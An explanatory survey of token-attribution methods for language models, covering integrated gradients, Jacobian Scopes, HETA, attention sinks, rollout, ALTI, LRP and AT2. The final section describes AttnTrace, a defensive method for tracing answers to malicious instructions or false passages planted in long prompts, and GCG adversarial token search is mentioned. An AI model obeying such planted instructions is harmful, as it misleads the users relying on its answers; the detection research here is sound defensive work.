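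Completeness does not determine how the total is divided among the inputs, because any smooth path from the baseline to the input satisfies it, and different paths divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller number all along the straight path, whereas Shapley values give each input half. They concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note this in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* and prove uniqueness under other sets of conditions.

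A more practical objection is that little can be inferred from the total about how the model behaves near the actual input. For example, min(x, 1) and x/2 both get an integrated-gradients score of 1 at x = 2 with a baseline of 0. Lowering x to 1.5 leaves the first function unchanged and lowers the second by 0.25, a difference that can't be inferred from the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this for methods that are complete and linear, where linear means that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. For moderately rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour, including its behaviour near the input. They recommend defining the task first and note that running the model repeatedly may then work better than a complex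 scoring method.

### Baselines and paths for words

A black picture is a fairly natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a vector of zeros. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three alternatives (the embedding of a mask token, the embedding of a padding token, and the average of all embeddings) and reports that the choice affects how well the method performs. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. But a language model gives every token a probability even when its prompt consists of zero vectors, so its log-probabilities are generally far from zero. The scores then explain the difference between the model's output for the real prompt and its output for the baseline.

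The straight path is also doubtful, because the point halfway between "Berlin" and a zero vector usually matches no word, and the model never saw such an input in training. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, measured the average distance from points on the path to the nearest real word and bent the path to pass closer to real words. For the model RoBERTa on the sentiment dataset SST2, this cut the average distance from 0.67 to between 0.44 and 0.46.

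Tests compared the bent and straight paths on three small sentiment classifiers and three datasets, by removing the top-scoring words or keeping only those. The bent path did better in eight of the nine combinations of classifier and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB film reviews, where the straight path did better even though its points lay farther from real words. Staying near real words seems to help, but other factors must also affect the results.

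Ordinary integrated gradients also moves every word toward the baseline at the same time, so the model processes whole sentences of partly altered words. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time and leaves the others unchanged. By completeness, the scores for the numbers in that word's embedding then sum to the difference between f for the full text and f for the text with only that word at its baseline. If the baseline is a mask token, this sum is exactly the effect of masking the word, which a single extra forward pass would give directly.

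In current generative models, the early part of the integration path can dominate the result. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026; a different Liu from AttriBoT's lead author) examined the gradients along this path in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Near the zero baseline, the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the first few tokens. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention but contribute little content. Further along the path, words such as "and" often scored highest. In their example, the model predicted that a person was "liberal", and the plain gradient norm highlighted the word "Columbia". Integrated gradients largely obscured that word and required about 20 times as much computation.

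"Columbia" is a plausible explanation, but nobody had established separately that the model relied on it. The paper's conclusion that integrated gradients performs poorly for language models is also too broad, since the method scored best in one of the paper's own benchmark comparisons.

### Why a change in the whole distribution is second-order

All the scores so far explain a single number, such as one token's logit. KL divergence measures change across the whole next-token distribution. It works well as a target when a tester removes a token, but it fails as a target for gradients. KL divergence from the original prediction is zero at the unperturbed prompt and never negative, so the unperturbed prompt is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Every prompt token would therefore get a gradient score of exactly zero, however important it was.

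The information is in the curvature of the valley. Suppose a nudge changes the logit of each token v by a small amount δ(v). Substituting the new logits into the softmax formula gives

KL = log( Σ p(v) exp(δ(v)) ) − Σ p(v) δ(v)

For small changes the first-order terms cancel, which leaves

KL ≈ ½ × variance of δ(v), weighting each token by p(v)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it contributes nothing to the result because the change has no variance. The result grows with the square of the change. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising the more likely token's logit by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of 0.00044. Raising it by 0.2 produces 0.0017, about four times as much.

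To connect this to the prompt, let y be the final list of numbers at the last position, which the model multiplies by a matrix W to get the logits. Let J be the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each number in y changes with each number in one prompt token's embedding. A small nudge d to the embedding changes y by about J d and the logits by about W J d. Putting this into the variance formula gives

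KL ≈ ½ × dᵀ Jᵀ F J d, where F = Wᵀ ( diag(p) − p pᵀ ) W

Here p is the list of next-token probabilities, diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal, and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The Fisher information matrix F describes how strongly the distribution changes with each possible change in y.

A second-order formula usually also needs the curvature of the network itself, which takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues show that this formula doesn't need it, because the chain rule multiplies that curvature by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero at the starting point.

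### The three Jacobian Scopes

The full Jacobian would take one backward pass for each number in y, often thousands. Liu and colleagues therefore choose a single direction v in the space of y and compute

influence = ‖ vᵀ J ‖

A token's influence is the length of a vector-Jacobian product, the gradient of vᵀy with respect to the token's embedding. To first order, a change of length ε in the embedding can change vᵀy by up to ε times the influence. One backward pass from vᵀy gives the influence of every prompt token. The choice of v determines which change in y the influence measures.

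| Variant | Direction v | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The row of W for a chosen token | That token's logit |
| Fisher Scope | The direction to which the distribution is most sensitive | The whole next-token distribution |
| Temperature Scope | y divided by its own length | How sharply peaked the distribution is |

Semantic Scope is just the gradient norm with a logit as the target, since vᵀy is then the logit itself.

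Fisher Scope uses the leading eigenvector of F. Averaged over random small nudges, the KL divergence is proportional to

Σ λᵢ × ‖ uᵢᵀ J ‖²

where the uᵢ are the eigenvectors of F and each λᵢ measures the distribution's sensitivity in that direction. Fisher Scope keeps only the largest term and drops the constant λ₁. That looks like a severe cut. In the billion-parameter Llama model, the leading direction accounted for only about 37% of the total of the λᵢ. Yet using up to 256 directions improved the test results only marginally, while the number of backward passes rose in proportion.

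Temperature Scope uses the length of y as a measure of the model's confidence. Stretching y without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor, which makes the distribution more peaked and lowers its entropy. Changing a token generally changes the direction of y too, so the score captures only part of the change in the model's uncertainty.

The distribution-level variants are most useful when many continuations are acceptable. Liu and colleagues gave a Llama model a series of numbers to continue, and it spread its probability over about 20 plausible next values. Semantic Scope could explain only why a single value, such as "84", was likely. Temperature Scope instead highlighted earlier stretches of the series that resembled the most recent one.

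### How the Scopes did in ablation tests

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on 2,000 passages. Half came from LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a story passage from clues spread across many sentences. The other half came from IWSLT2017, a set of German talks with English translations, where the model predicts the last word of the translation. In each passage, they replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors, measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell each time, and combined the three falls into one number.

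These results are for the larger model in each of three families. A more negative number means a bigger fall, which is a better score.

| Model and dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, IWSLT2017 | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
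| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT2017 | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, IWSLT2017 | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

Across six models and two datasets, the best Scope significantly beat the best older gradient method in 10 of 12 settings, and that Scope was always Fisher or Temperature Scope. On IWSLT2017, the difference was too small to show which method was better with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and integrated gradients clearly beat the best Scope with Gemma-3 4B.

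Fisher and Temperature Scope did surprisingly well, given that the test measures the probability of the correct token and neither score uses information about which token is correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's most likely predictions depend on the same prompt tokens that shift the whole distribution.

The improvements are small, though. Even in the setting with the largest gap, LAMBADA with Qwen2.5 3B, gradient times input covered nearly nine-tenths of the distance from random deletion to the best Scope. Liu and colleagues also picked the best Scope and the better of the two older methods using the same passages as the significance tests, which makes those tests somewhat lenient. This probably doesn't explain the overall result, since Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both older methods in 11 of the 12 settings.

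A larger concern is that they took vector lengths for both older methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which discards the sign and, for integrated gradients, completeness as well. The signed versions might have done better on this test, because using signed scores could avoid deleting tokens that made the correct answer less likely.

The one clear loss also depended on what replaced the deleted tokens. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with padding tokens instead of zero vectors, Temperature Scope scored −0.48 in that setting and integrated gradients scored −0.42. With padding tokens, a Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 settings, although the methods differed by at most 0.02 with Gemma-3 1B.

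### Adding curvature and masking

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, presented at the ICLR conference, respond to saturation by combining three kinds of evidence about each prompt token i:

score(i) = M(i) × ( β S(i) + γ KL(i) )

- M(i) estimates how much information flows from the token to the predicted position, based on attention weights and the size of the values they carry. These shares sum to one over the prompt.
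- S(i) measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient itself changes as the token's embedding moves. It comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target's log-probability. That matrix is far too large to compute in full, so the method estimates S(i) by multiplying it by random vectors.
- KL(i) is the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the token masked, which is a removal effect.

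Pramanik and colleagues set both β and γ to 0.5. Because M(i) multiplies everything else, a token with a tiny share gets a tiny score even if masking it changes the prediction a lot.

The second derivative can reveal an input's importance where the gradient is zero but the function curves, though not where the function is flat. For example, the first and second derivatives of min(x, 1) are both zero at x = 2. The same is true of max(x₁ + x₂ − 2, 0) at (0, 0), the paper's example of a failing gradient. In such cases only the masking term can detect that the input matters.

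Pramanik and colleagues' main test removes tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, and measures how far the output shifts. With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3 on a dataset of long-distance word relationships, against 1.87 for integrated gradients. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that tests of this type can favour a method just because its scores are larger on average, since that changes how much of the prompt is kept. Pramanik and colleagues also ran a standard deletion test on the same model and dataset, in which only the ranking of the tokens by score matters. HETA still came first, but its lead was much smaller, at 0.60 against 0.59 for another method, GiLOT, and 0.52 for integrated gradients.

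They also built 2,000 prompts, each containing a story passage, a science passage and a question about the science. A good score should be higher for the science passage than for the story. Two OpenAI models marked the words needed for the answer, and the researchers kept only the words both had marked. Two human experts checked 200 of the prompts and agreed with about 93% of the marked words.

The measure is the share of importance on the marked words minus the share on the story. Because the shares sum to one, it can't exceed 1. The paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, so these numbers can't be the measure as defined. The test also assumes that the model got the answer from the prompt. One of its questions is where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, which a model could easily answer from what it learned in training. If it did, a faithful score might give the science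 passage little weight.

Pramanik and colleagues also removed each component of their method in turn. In a test that replaced the correct answer in the text with a plausible wrong one, the full method averaged 0.63 over four models. It scored 0.53 without curvature, 0.49 without masking and 0.45 without the attention-based factor. Curvature contributed, but less than the other two components.

The methods differ widely in cost. For an invented prompt of 2,000 tokens and one output token, they need roughly the following:

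| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm or gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Any one Jacobian Scope | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| HETA without shortcuts | about 2,001 | At least one Hessian-vector product per token |

### When a nudge and a real substitution disagree

A gradient can also predict what will happen if one word replaces another. The estimate multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings:

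change in f ≈ Σ (newⱼ − oldⱼ) × ∂f/∂xⱼ

This estimate is most accurate over short distances, but most words are not close to each other. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that make models malfunction, therefore searches only among tokens close to the current one.

*ADAPT* (2026) compared such estimates with real substitutions. It examined GCG, a search method that swaps prompt tokens to lower some loss and uses gradients to decide which swaps to try. The swaps predicted to lower the loss most accounted for a disproportionate share of the real improvements. But improvements were spread almost evenly through the middle of the ranking, so the gradient was little help in predicting which of those swaps would work. The gradient also favoured certain common tokens and consistently undervalued others that would have lowered the loss.

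The disagreement can go in either direction. In the next table, a word's embedding is the single number 2, and its replacement's embedding is 0.

| | min(x, 1) | x(2 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| Output with the original word, x = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output with the replacement, x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at x = 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | −4 |
| Output lost by the real substitution | 1 | 0 |

A gradient score can be zero for a word whose replacement changes the output, as with min(x, 1), and high for a word whose replacement changes nothing, as with x(2 − x).

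Both numbers are correct. The gradient measures how the output would change if the embedding moved slightly, which is useful for studying how stable a prediction is or for choosing which tokens to test first. The substitution shows what the model would have done with a different word in the prompt. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this distinction in its definition of faithfulness, under which scores are faithful only relative to a stated set of changes. It counts gradient methods as unfaithful because they measure the effect of tiny changes, which are not the changes people have in mind.

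To test whether a model answered "Berlin" because the source text named Berlin, we can replace the city in the text and see whether the answer changes. If the model is already certain of its answer, the gradient for "Berlin" in the text could be close to zero even though changing the word to "Munich" would change the answer.

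## Importance as attention

Attention weights require no deletions and no backward pass, because the model computes them anyway whenever it processes a prompt. They also look like importance scores already, since in each head they are positive shares that sum to one. But they are only one part of what a head computes. In the form that Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, give it, a head working at position i produces

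output(i) = Σ α(i, j) × f(xⱼ)

α(i, j) = exp( q(i)·k(j) / √d ) / Σ exp( q(i)·k(m) / √d )

f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

The first sum runs over j and the second over m. In a generative model, both cover position i and all earlier positions. The query q(i) and each key k(j) are lists of d numbers, and xⱼ is the list of numbers the layer receives at position j. W_V and b_V turn xⱼ into a value, and W_O converts that value into the form the head adds at position i. The attention weight α(i, j) depends only on the query and the keys, but the amount added also depends on f(xⱼ).

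### Why a large weight can mean little use

Suppose a head gives one position a weight of 0.8, but f(xⱼ) there has a length of only 0.05. That position contributes a vector of length 0.04. Another position has a quarter of the weight, 0.2, but f(xⱼ) there has a length of 1, so it contributes a vector of length 0.2, which is five times as long.

After the first layer, a position also holds information from earlier tokens, as "Berlin" does in the Germany prompt. A later head that puts weight on that position could be collecting any of that information. Different sets of attention weights can also lead to nearly the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as the core of a 2019 dispute over attention as explanation.

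Finally, much of the weight often goes to an attention sink, usually the first token, whatever it is. Xiao and colleagues named the effect while trying to process long streams of text efficiently, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). They stored keys and values only for the most recent tokens. Once this discarded the first few tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping just four initial tokens in storage fixed the problem. A sink can therefore have both a large weight and a large removal effect, even though it carries almost no content.

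### Why attention sinks form

The most common explanation is that softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even at positions where no token is useful to it. If it puts the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, its output is also close to zero.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two heads in real models, both from earlier research, that behave this way. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token. A head in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code but puts its weight on the first position on Wikipedia text.

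Ran-Milo turned this pattern into a small task and proved that softmax attention can't solve it without a sink. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the beginning-of-text token, at one marked position, and zero everywhere else. If a noticeable share of the weight at an unmarked position falls on ordinary tokens, the model can output zero there only by shrinking those tokens' value vectors to almost nothing. But it needs the same value vectors to compute the average at the marked position. It therefore has to put nearly all the weight on the beginning-of-text token at every unmarked position.

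That result is for a single layer. With several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at one unmarked position in at least one layer. The models in the proof also consist of attention alone, without feed-forward layers. There is still good evidence that softmax is responsible, because models using ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, solved the same task without a sink, both in the proof and in training experiments. Some newer designs remove the need for a sink by adding a gate that lets a head output nothing.

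Researchers are less sure how a trained model builds its sink. In Llama-2-7B, the attention weight on the first token jumps at around the second layer, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the magnitude of that token's internal vector rises sharply at the same layer. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced a circuit behind the sink in GPT-2, but each component of that circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks, so there is probably no single mechanism. Some researchers also think models store information at sinks for later use, in which case the sinks would not be empty.

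Dropping the first token from the scores is an incomplete fix because other tokens can also be attention sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found additional, weaker sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the sinks in the translation model NLLB-200 are language tags and punctuation marks rather than fixed positions.

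### Weighting by the length of what is added

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed scoring each position by the length of the vector it contributes, ‖α(i, j) f(xⱼ)‖. They tested this on 992 Wikipedia passages with BERT, an older transformer that processes a whole text at once instead of generating it from left to right.

BERT gives very large attention weights to the separator tokens that mark the end of a paragraph, but these tokens contribute little because their vectors are short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, so the two tended to cancel, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words through vector length rather than attention, since a word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight.

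Scoring each token by the length of its attention-weighted value vector corrects for attention sinks whose value vectors are small. But length ignores direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions both get high scores even though they cancel when the head adds them up. The method also describes only one layer at a time, so it can't trace a contribution back to a prompt token.

### Following attention through the layers

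Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addresses the mixing between layers. Each layer adds its result to the list already at a position instead of replacing it, through what engineers call a residual connection. Rollout assumes that the old list and the new material matter equally:

A = 0.5 × attention weights + 0.5 × identity matrix

The attention weights here are averages over all the heads in a layer. Multiplying the matrices A of successive layers gives each prompt token's share in each final position. This share is the sum of the strengths of all the paths by which information could have travelled from the token to that position, and a path's strength is the product of the layer-to-layer shares along it.

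Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the shares as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from a final position back to each token. A path can carry only as much as its smallest share.

They tested both on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they compared the scores with the effect of replacing each token with an unknown-word marker. The table gives the average rank correlations.

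| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Raw attention matches the removal effects only in the first layer, as one would expect if later positions hold mixtures of information from several tokens. Rollout and flow match them better in deeper layers. But in a pretrained sentiment classifier, all three correlated only weakly with gradients. Over 100 sentences, the final-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

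Rollout has a worse problem in models that generate text, where it favors early tokens. Suppose a prompt has two tokens and every layer splits the second token's attention evenly between them. With the residual connection included, the second position keeps 75% of its own list at each layer and takes 25% from the first. After 12 layers, the second token's share of its own position is 0.75¹², or about 3%. The first token has the other 97%, although no head gave it more attention than the second. This happens because the first token can only attend to itself, so it keeps all of its own share. Abnar and Zuidema warn about this bias and recommend first adjusting for how many positions each token can attend to.

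Rollout also ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and it assumes an equal split between old and new material. Its scores are the same for every output token, so it can't be used to answer questions like "why Berlin and not Munich?"

### Splitting the logit among the tokens

ALTI keeps rollout's multiplication across layers but replaces the attention weights with better estimates of each position's contribution. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, write the output y of a whole attention block as a sum of vectors Tⱼ, one for each position j, plus constants. The sum covers all the heads, the residual connection and the normalisation step. A position's contribution is larger the closer its vector lies to the output:

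contribution of j = max( 0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖ )

Each contribution is then divided by the total so that the contributions sum to one. The norm ‖·‖ is the sum of absolute values, which keeps a few unusually large entries from dominating.

Suppose each vector has a single entry and three positions supply 5, −2 and 1, for an output of 4. Ranking by vector length puts the second position above the third. In ALTI, the unscaled contributions are 3, 0 and 1. The second position gets zero because its value has the opposite sign to the output. This avoids counting opposition as support, but the zero also hides the fact that the position reduced the output.

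In deletion tests on three BERT-type models, ALTI did better than rollout and the gradient methods on all four datasets. The differences were small for short sentences but clear for longer reviews.

ALTI still describes how information mixes, without reference to any particular output token. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, add that reference. The final list at the last position is the sum of everything the layers added to it, and a logit is a linear function of that list. So the logit also splits into a sum:

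logit of w = starting embedding's part + feed-forward layers' parts + attention layers' parts

Each attention layer's part of the logit is split by position, and ALTI's shares then divide each position's amount among the prompt tokens. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". ALTI gives "upon" half of the first position's amount and a quarter of the second's, so it gets 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The amounts can be negative, and subtracting the results for two output tokens shows how each prompt token affected the choice between them.

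They applied this method, ALTI-Logit, to sentences where grammar determines the right word. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the singular "has" depends on "report". ALTI-Logit highlighted "report", while leave-one-out and two gradient scores highlighted other words and disagreed with one another. Across six models, ALTI-Logit and a simpler version that ignores mixing consistently ranked the grammatically relevant words higher than the older methods did. ALTI-Logit's advantage was clearest when the relevant word was far from the verb. The test assumes that the models used the grammatically relevant word, but a model can sometimes get the verb right in another way.

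Another comparison, by Ferrando and colleagues, used a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word to the German word with the highest score and checked the pairs against human judgements. In the best layer, the error rate was 48.6% for raw attention weights, 41.4% for vector lengths and 26.0% for contributions to the logit. This favours the logit method, but agreement with human word pairs is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

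The method's main omission is that it doesn't trace the feed-forward layers' contributions to the logit back to prompt tokens. In GPT-2 Small, for example, one unit in a late feed-forward layer raises the logits of singular nouns relative to plural ones after "this" or "that". The prediction depends on that word, but the method credits the layer. The method also treats the attention weights as fixed, so if a token mattered because it directed a head's attention to another token, only the other token gets credit.

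### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) includes the feed-forward layers. It starts with the number to be explained, such as a logit, and works back through the network, dividing the amount at each unit, called its relevance, among that unit's inputs. LRP is designed to conserve relevance, meaning that each layer passes back as much as it received, so the prompt tokens' scores should sum to the starting number.

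Gradient times input does not conserve relevance in a transformer. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that conservation can fail in attention heads. It also fails in normalisation layers, which divide a list of numbers by a measure of its size, so doubling the list leaves the output unchanged. The products of gradient and input sum to the rate at which the output changes as the whole list is scaled up. That rate is zero, so all the relevance is lost.

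LRP therefore needs special rules for each kind of operation. AttnLRP, introduced by Achtibat and colleagues (2024), follows relevance further into the attention mechanism than any other version. The rules below combine the description of AttnLRP in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) with standard LRP rules for the other layers.

- **Matrix multiplication.** Each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs add 2 and 1 to a unit that has a relevance of 6, they receive 4 and 2.
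- **Activation functions.** In the feed-forward layers, these pass relevance back unchanged, a rule that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes was missing from early versions for transformers.
- **Normalisation.** The usual approach treats the divisor as a constant, which makes the step linear.
- **Products of two computed quantities.** When a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, or a query by a key, each factor gets half.
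- **Softmax.** AttnLRP uses a linear approximation. If z is the score that a head gives a key before softmax and α is the resulting weight, the score's relevance is R(z) = z × ( R(α) − α × total relevance of all the weights ).

The softmax rule conserves relevance only in a loose sense. Suppose a head compares two keys with scores of 1 and 0, giving weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and one unit of relevance is assigned to the first weight. The first score then receives 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.73 goes to a constant in the approximation, so no token receives it.

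LRP requires only one forward and one backward pass. Tan and colleagues, who used it in their study of benchmark failures, describe how software can replace the ordinary gradient rules with LRP's rules and then compute gradient times input as usual.

You et al. found that conservation does not determine how relevance is divided. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, the equal-split rule assigns the three numbers relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, respectively. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the full 24. The order of operations also changed the scores in two small attention networks without softmax. The networks computed the same function in a different order, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

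They also compared several methods with leave-one-out scores on BERT classifiers for two sets of film reviews, the short SST and the longer IMDB. CP-LRP is an earlier variant that treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
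| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Ignoring how the attention weights were computed gave a much better match on SST but made a negligible difference on IMDB. You et al. attribute the difference on SST partly to the softmax approximation, which is poor when removing a token would change the weights a lot. In a test that deletes tokens in order of their scores, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST and slightly worse on IMDB, so neither variant is clearly better.

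Both variants divide up a logit from one run of the model. They don't estimate what the model would have done without a token, and the low correlations suggest that the two measurements differ greatly in practice. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies another omission, the relevance that belongs to a token's position rather than its content.

### Learning which heads to rely on

The corrections described so far use the model's architecture to estimate how much an attention weight matters. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang et al.) presents AT2, which learns this from data instead. Averaging the weights of all heads treats a head that copies facts the same as one that mostly attends to a sink. In one of the paper's examples, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attends to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the distances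 of his three field goals, while two others focus on seemingly unrelated parts of the text.

AT2 gives every head h in every layer l a coefficient θ and scores a piece of the prompt as

score(piece) = Σ θ(l, h) × attention(l, h, piece)

The attention term is the total weight that the head gives to the piece's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 1,024 coefficients. To find them, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 training examples and made 32 shortened versions of each, hiding each token with probability one half. They chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the log-odds of the original response across the shortened versions. AT2 uses the same idea as ContextCite but fits one set of coefficients for all prompts instead of new weights for each one.

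AT2 was tested on summarization and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on tracing a reasoning model's answer back to its intermediate reasoning. The measures were the linear datamodeling score and the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five top-scoring pieces. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and a gradient norm. It performed about as well as fitting a separate formula for each prompt to the results of many removals, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did quite poorly. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task.

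| Method | Cost of scoring one response | Cost in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | Almost nothing if the weights are stored | None |
| AT2 | Less than half a forward pass | About 64,000 forward passes |
| ContextCite | 32 or more forward passes | None |
| Gradient norm | One forward and one backward pass | None |

Including training, AT2 uses less compute than a method that runs 32 passes per response once it has scored about 2,000 responses. On HotpotQA, keeping only the passages that AT2 scored highest and asking the question again improved the answers more than selecting passages with averaged attention or with 32 removals.

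These results show that attention weights contain enough information to predict removal effects, but not that AT2 measures anything beyond those effects, since both its training and its tests rely on removals. AT2's score is also a sum, so it has the same difficulty with repeated facts as ContextCite. Its coefficients are fixed, which is a drawback if different heads matter for different tasks.

### Finding planted passages in long prompts

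*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention for a narrower purpose, to trace a model's answer back to text that someone hid in a long prompt to produce that answer. Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the obvious method, averaging the attention from the response to all the tokens in each passage, works poorly.

Within a passage, most of the attention goes to a few tokens, often punctuation marks such as full stops. Wang and colleagues suspect that these tokens, called attention sinks, gather information about the whole sentence. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest attention weights in each passage. Suppose one passage of 100 tokens has five tokens with a weight of 0.01 and 95 with 0.0001, while every token in another has 0.0006. The ordinary averages are 0.000595 and 0.0006, which puts the second passage slightly ahead. Averaging only the top five gives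 0.01 for the first passage and 0.0006 for the second.

Attention also gets diluted when several passages support the same answer. Because the weights sum to one, m tokens with identical keys can't get more than 1/m each. AttnTrace deals with this by scoring passages within 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages. If there are five planted passages, a subset contains two of them on average, so fewer of them split the attention.

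A passage's final score is its total over the subsets that contain it, divided by 30. This adds some avoidable noise, because a passage that happens to fall into 15 subsets will outscore an equally influential one that falls into 9.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the next table gives the share of the five top-scoring passages that were planted and the time taken per response. The MuSiQue prompts average about 11,000 words and contain the same malicious instruction in five places. The HotpotQA prompts contain 50 retrieved passages, and the attacker wrote five false ones for each question.

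| Method | MuSiQue: precision | Seconds | HotpotQA: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Response probability from each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate in both cases, although a much simpler test, giving the model one passage at a time, came close on MuSiQue. AT2 did worse than plain averaging on HotpotQA, which suggests that its coefficients transfer less well than Cohen-Wang and colleagues' results imply.

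Leave-one-out does poorly mostly because of how the test is scored. As with a fact stated twice, deleting one of five copies changes little, so its low scores are accurate. A method does well on the test by finding every planted passage, whether or not the model needed it. That is the right goal for an investigator, but it means the table does not rank the methods by faithfulness. In a separate test, the attack worked only if two planted passages were both present, and AttnTrace still recovered 98% to 99% of them.

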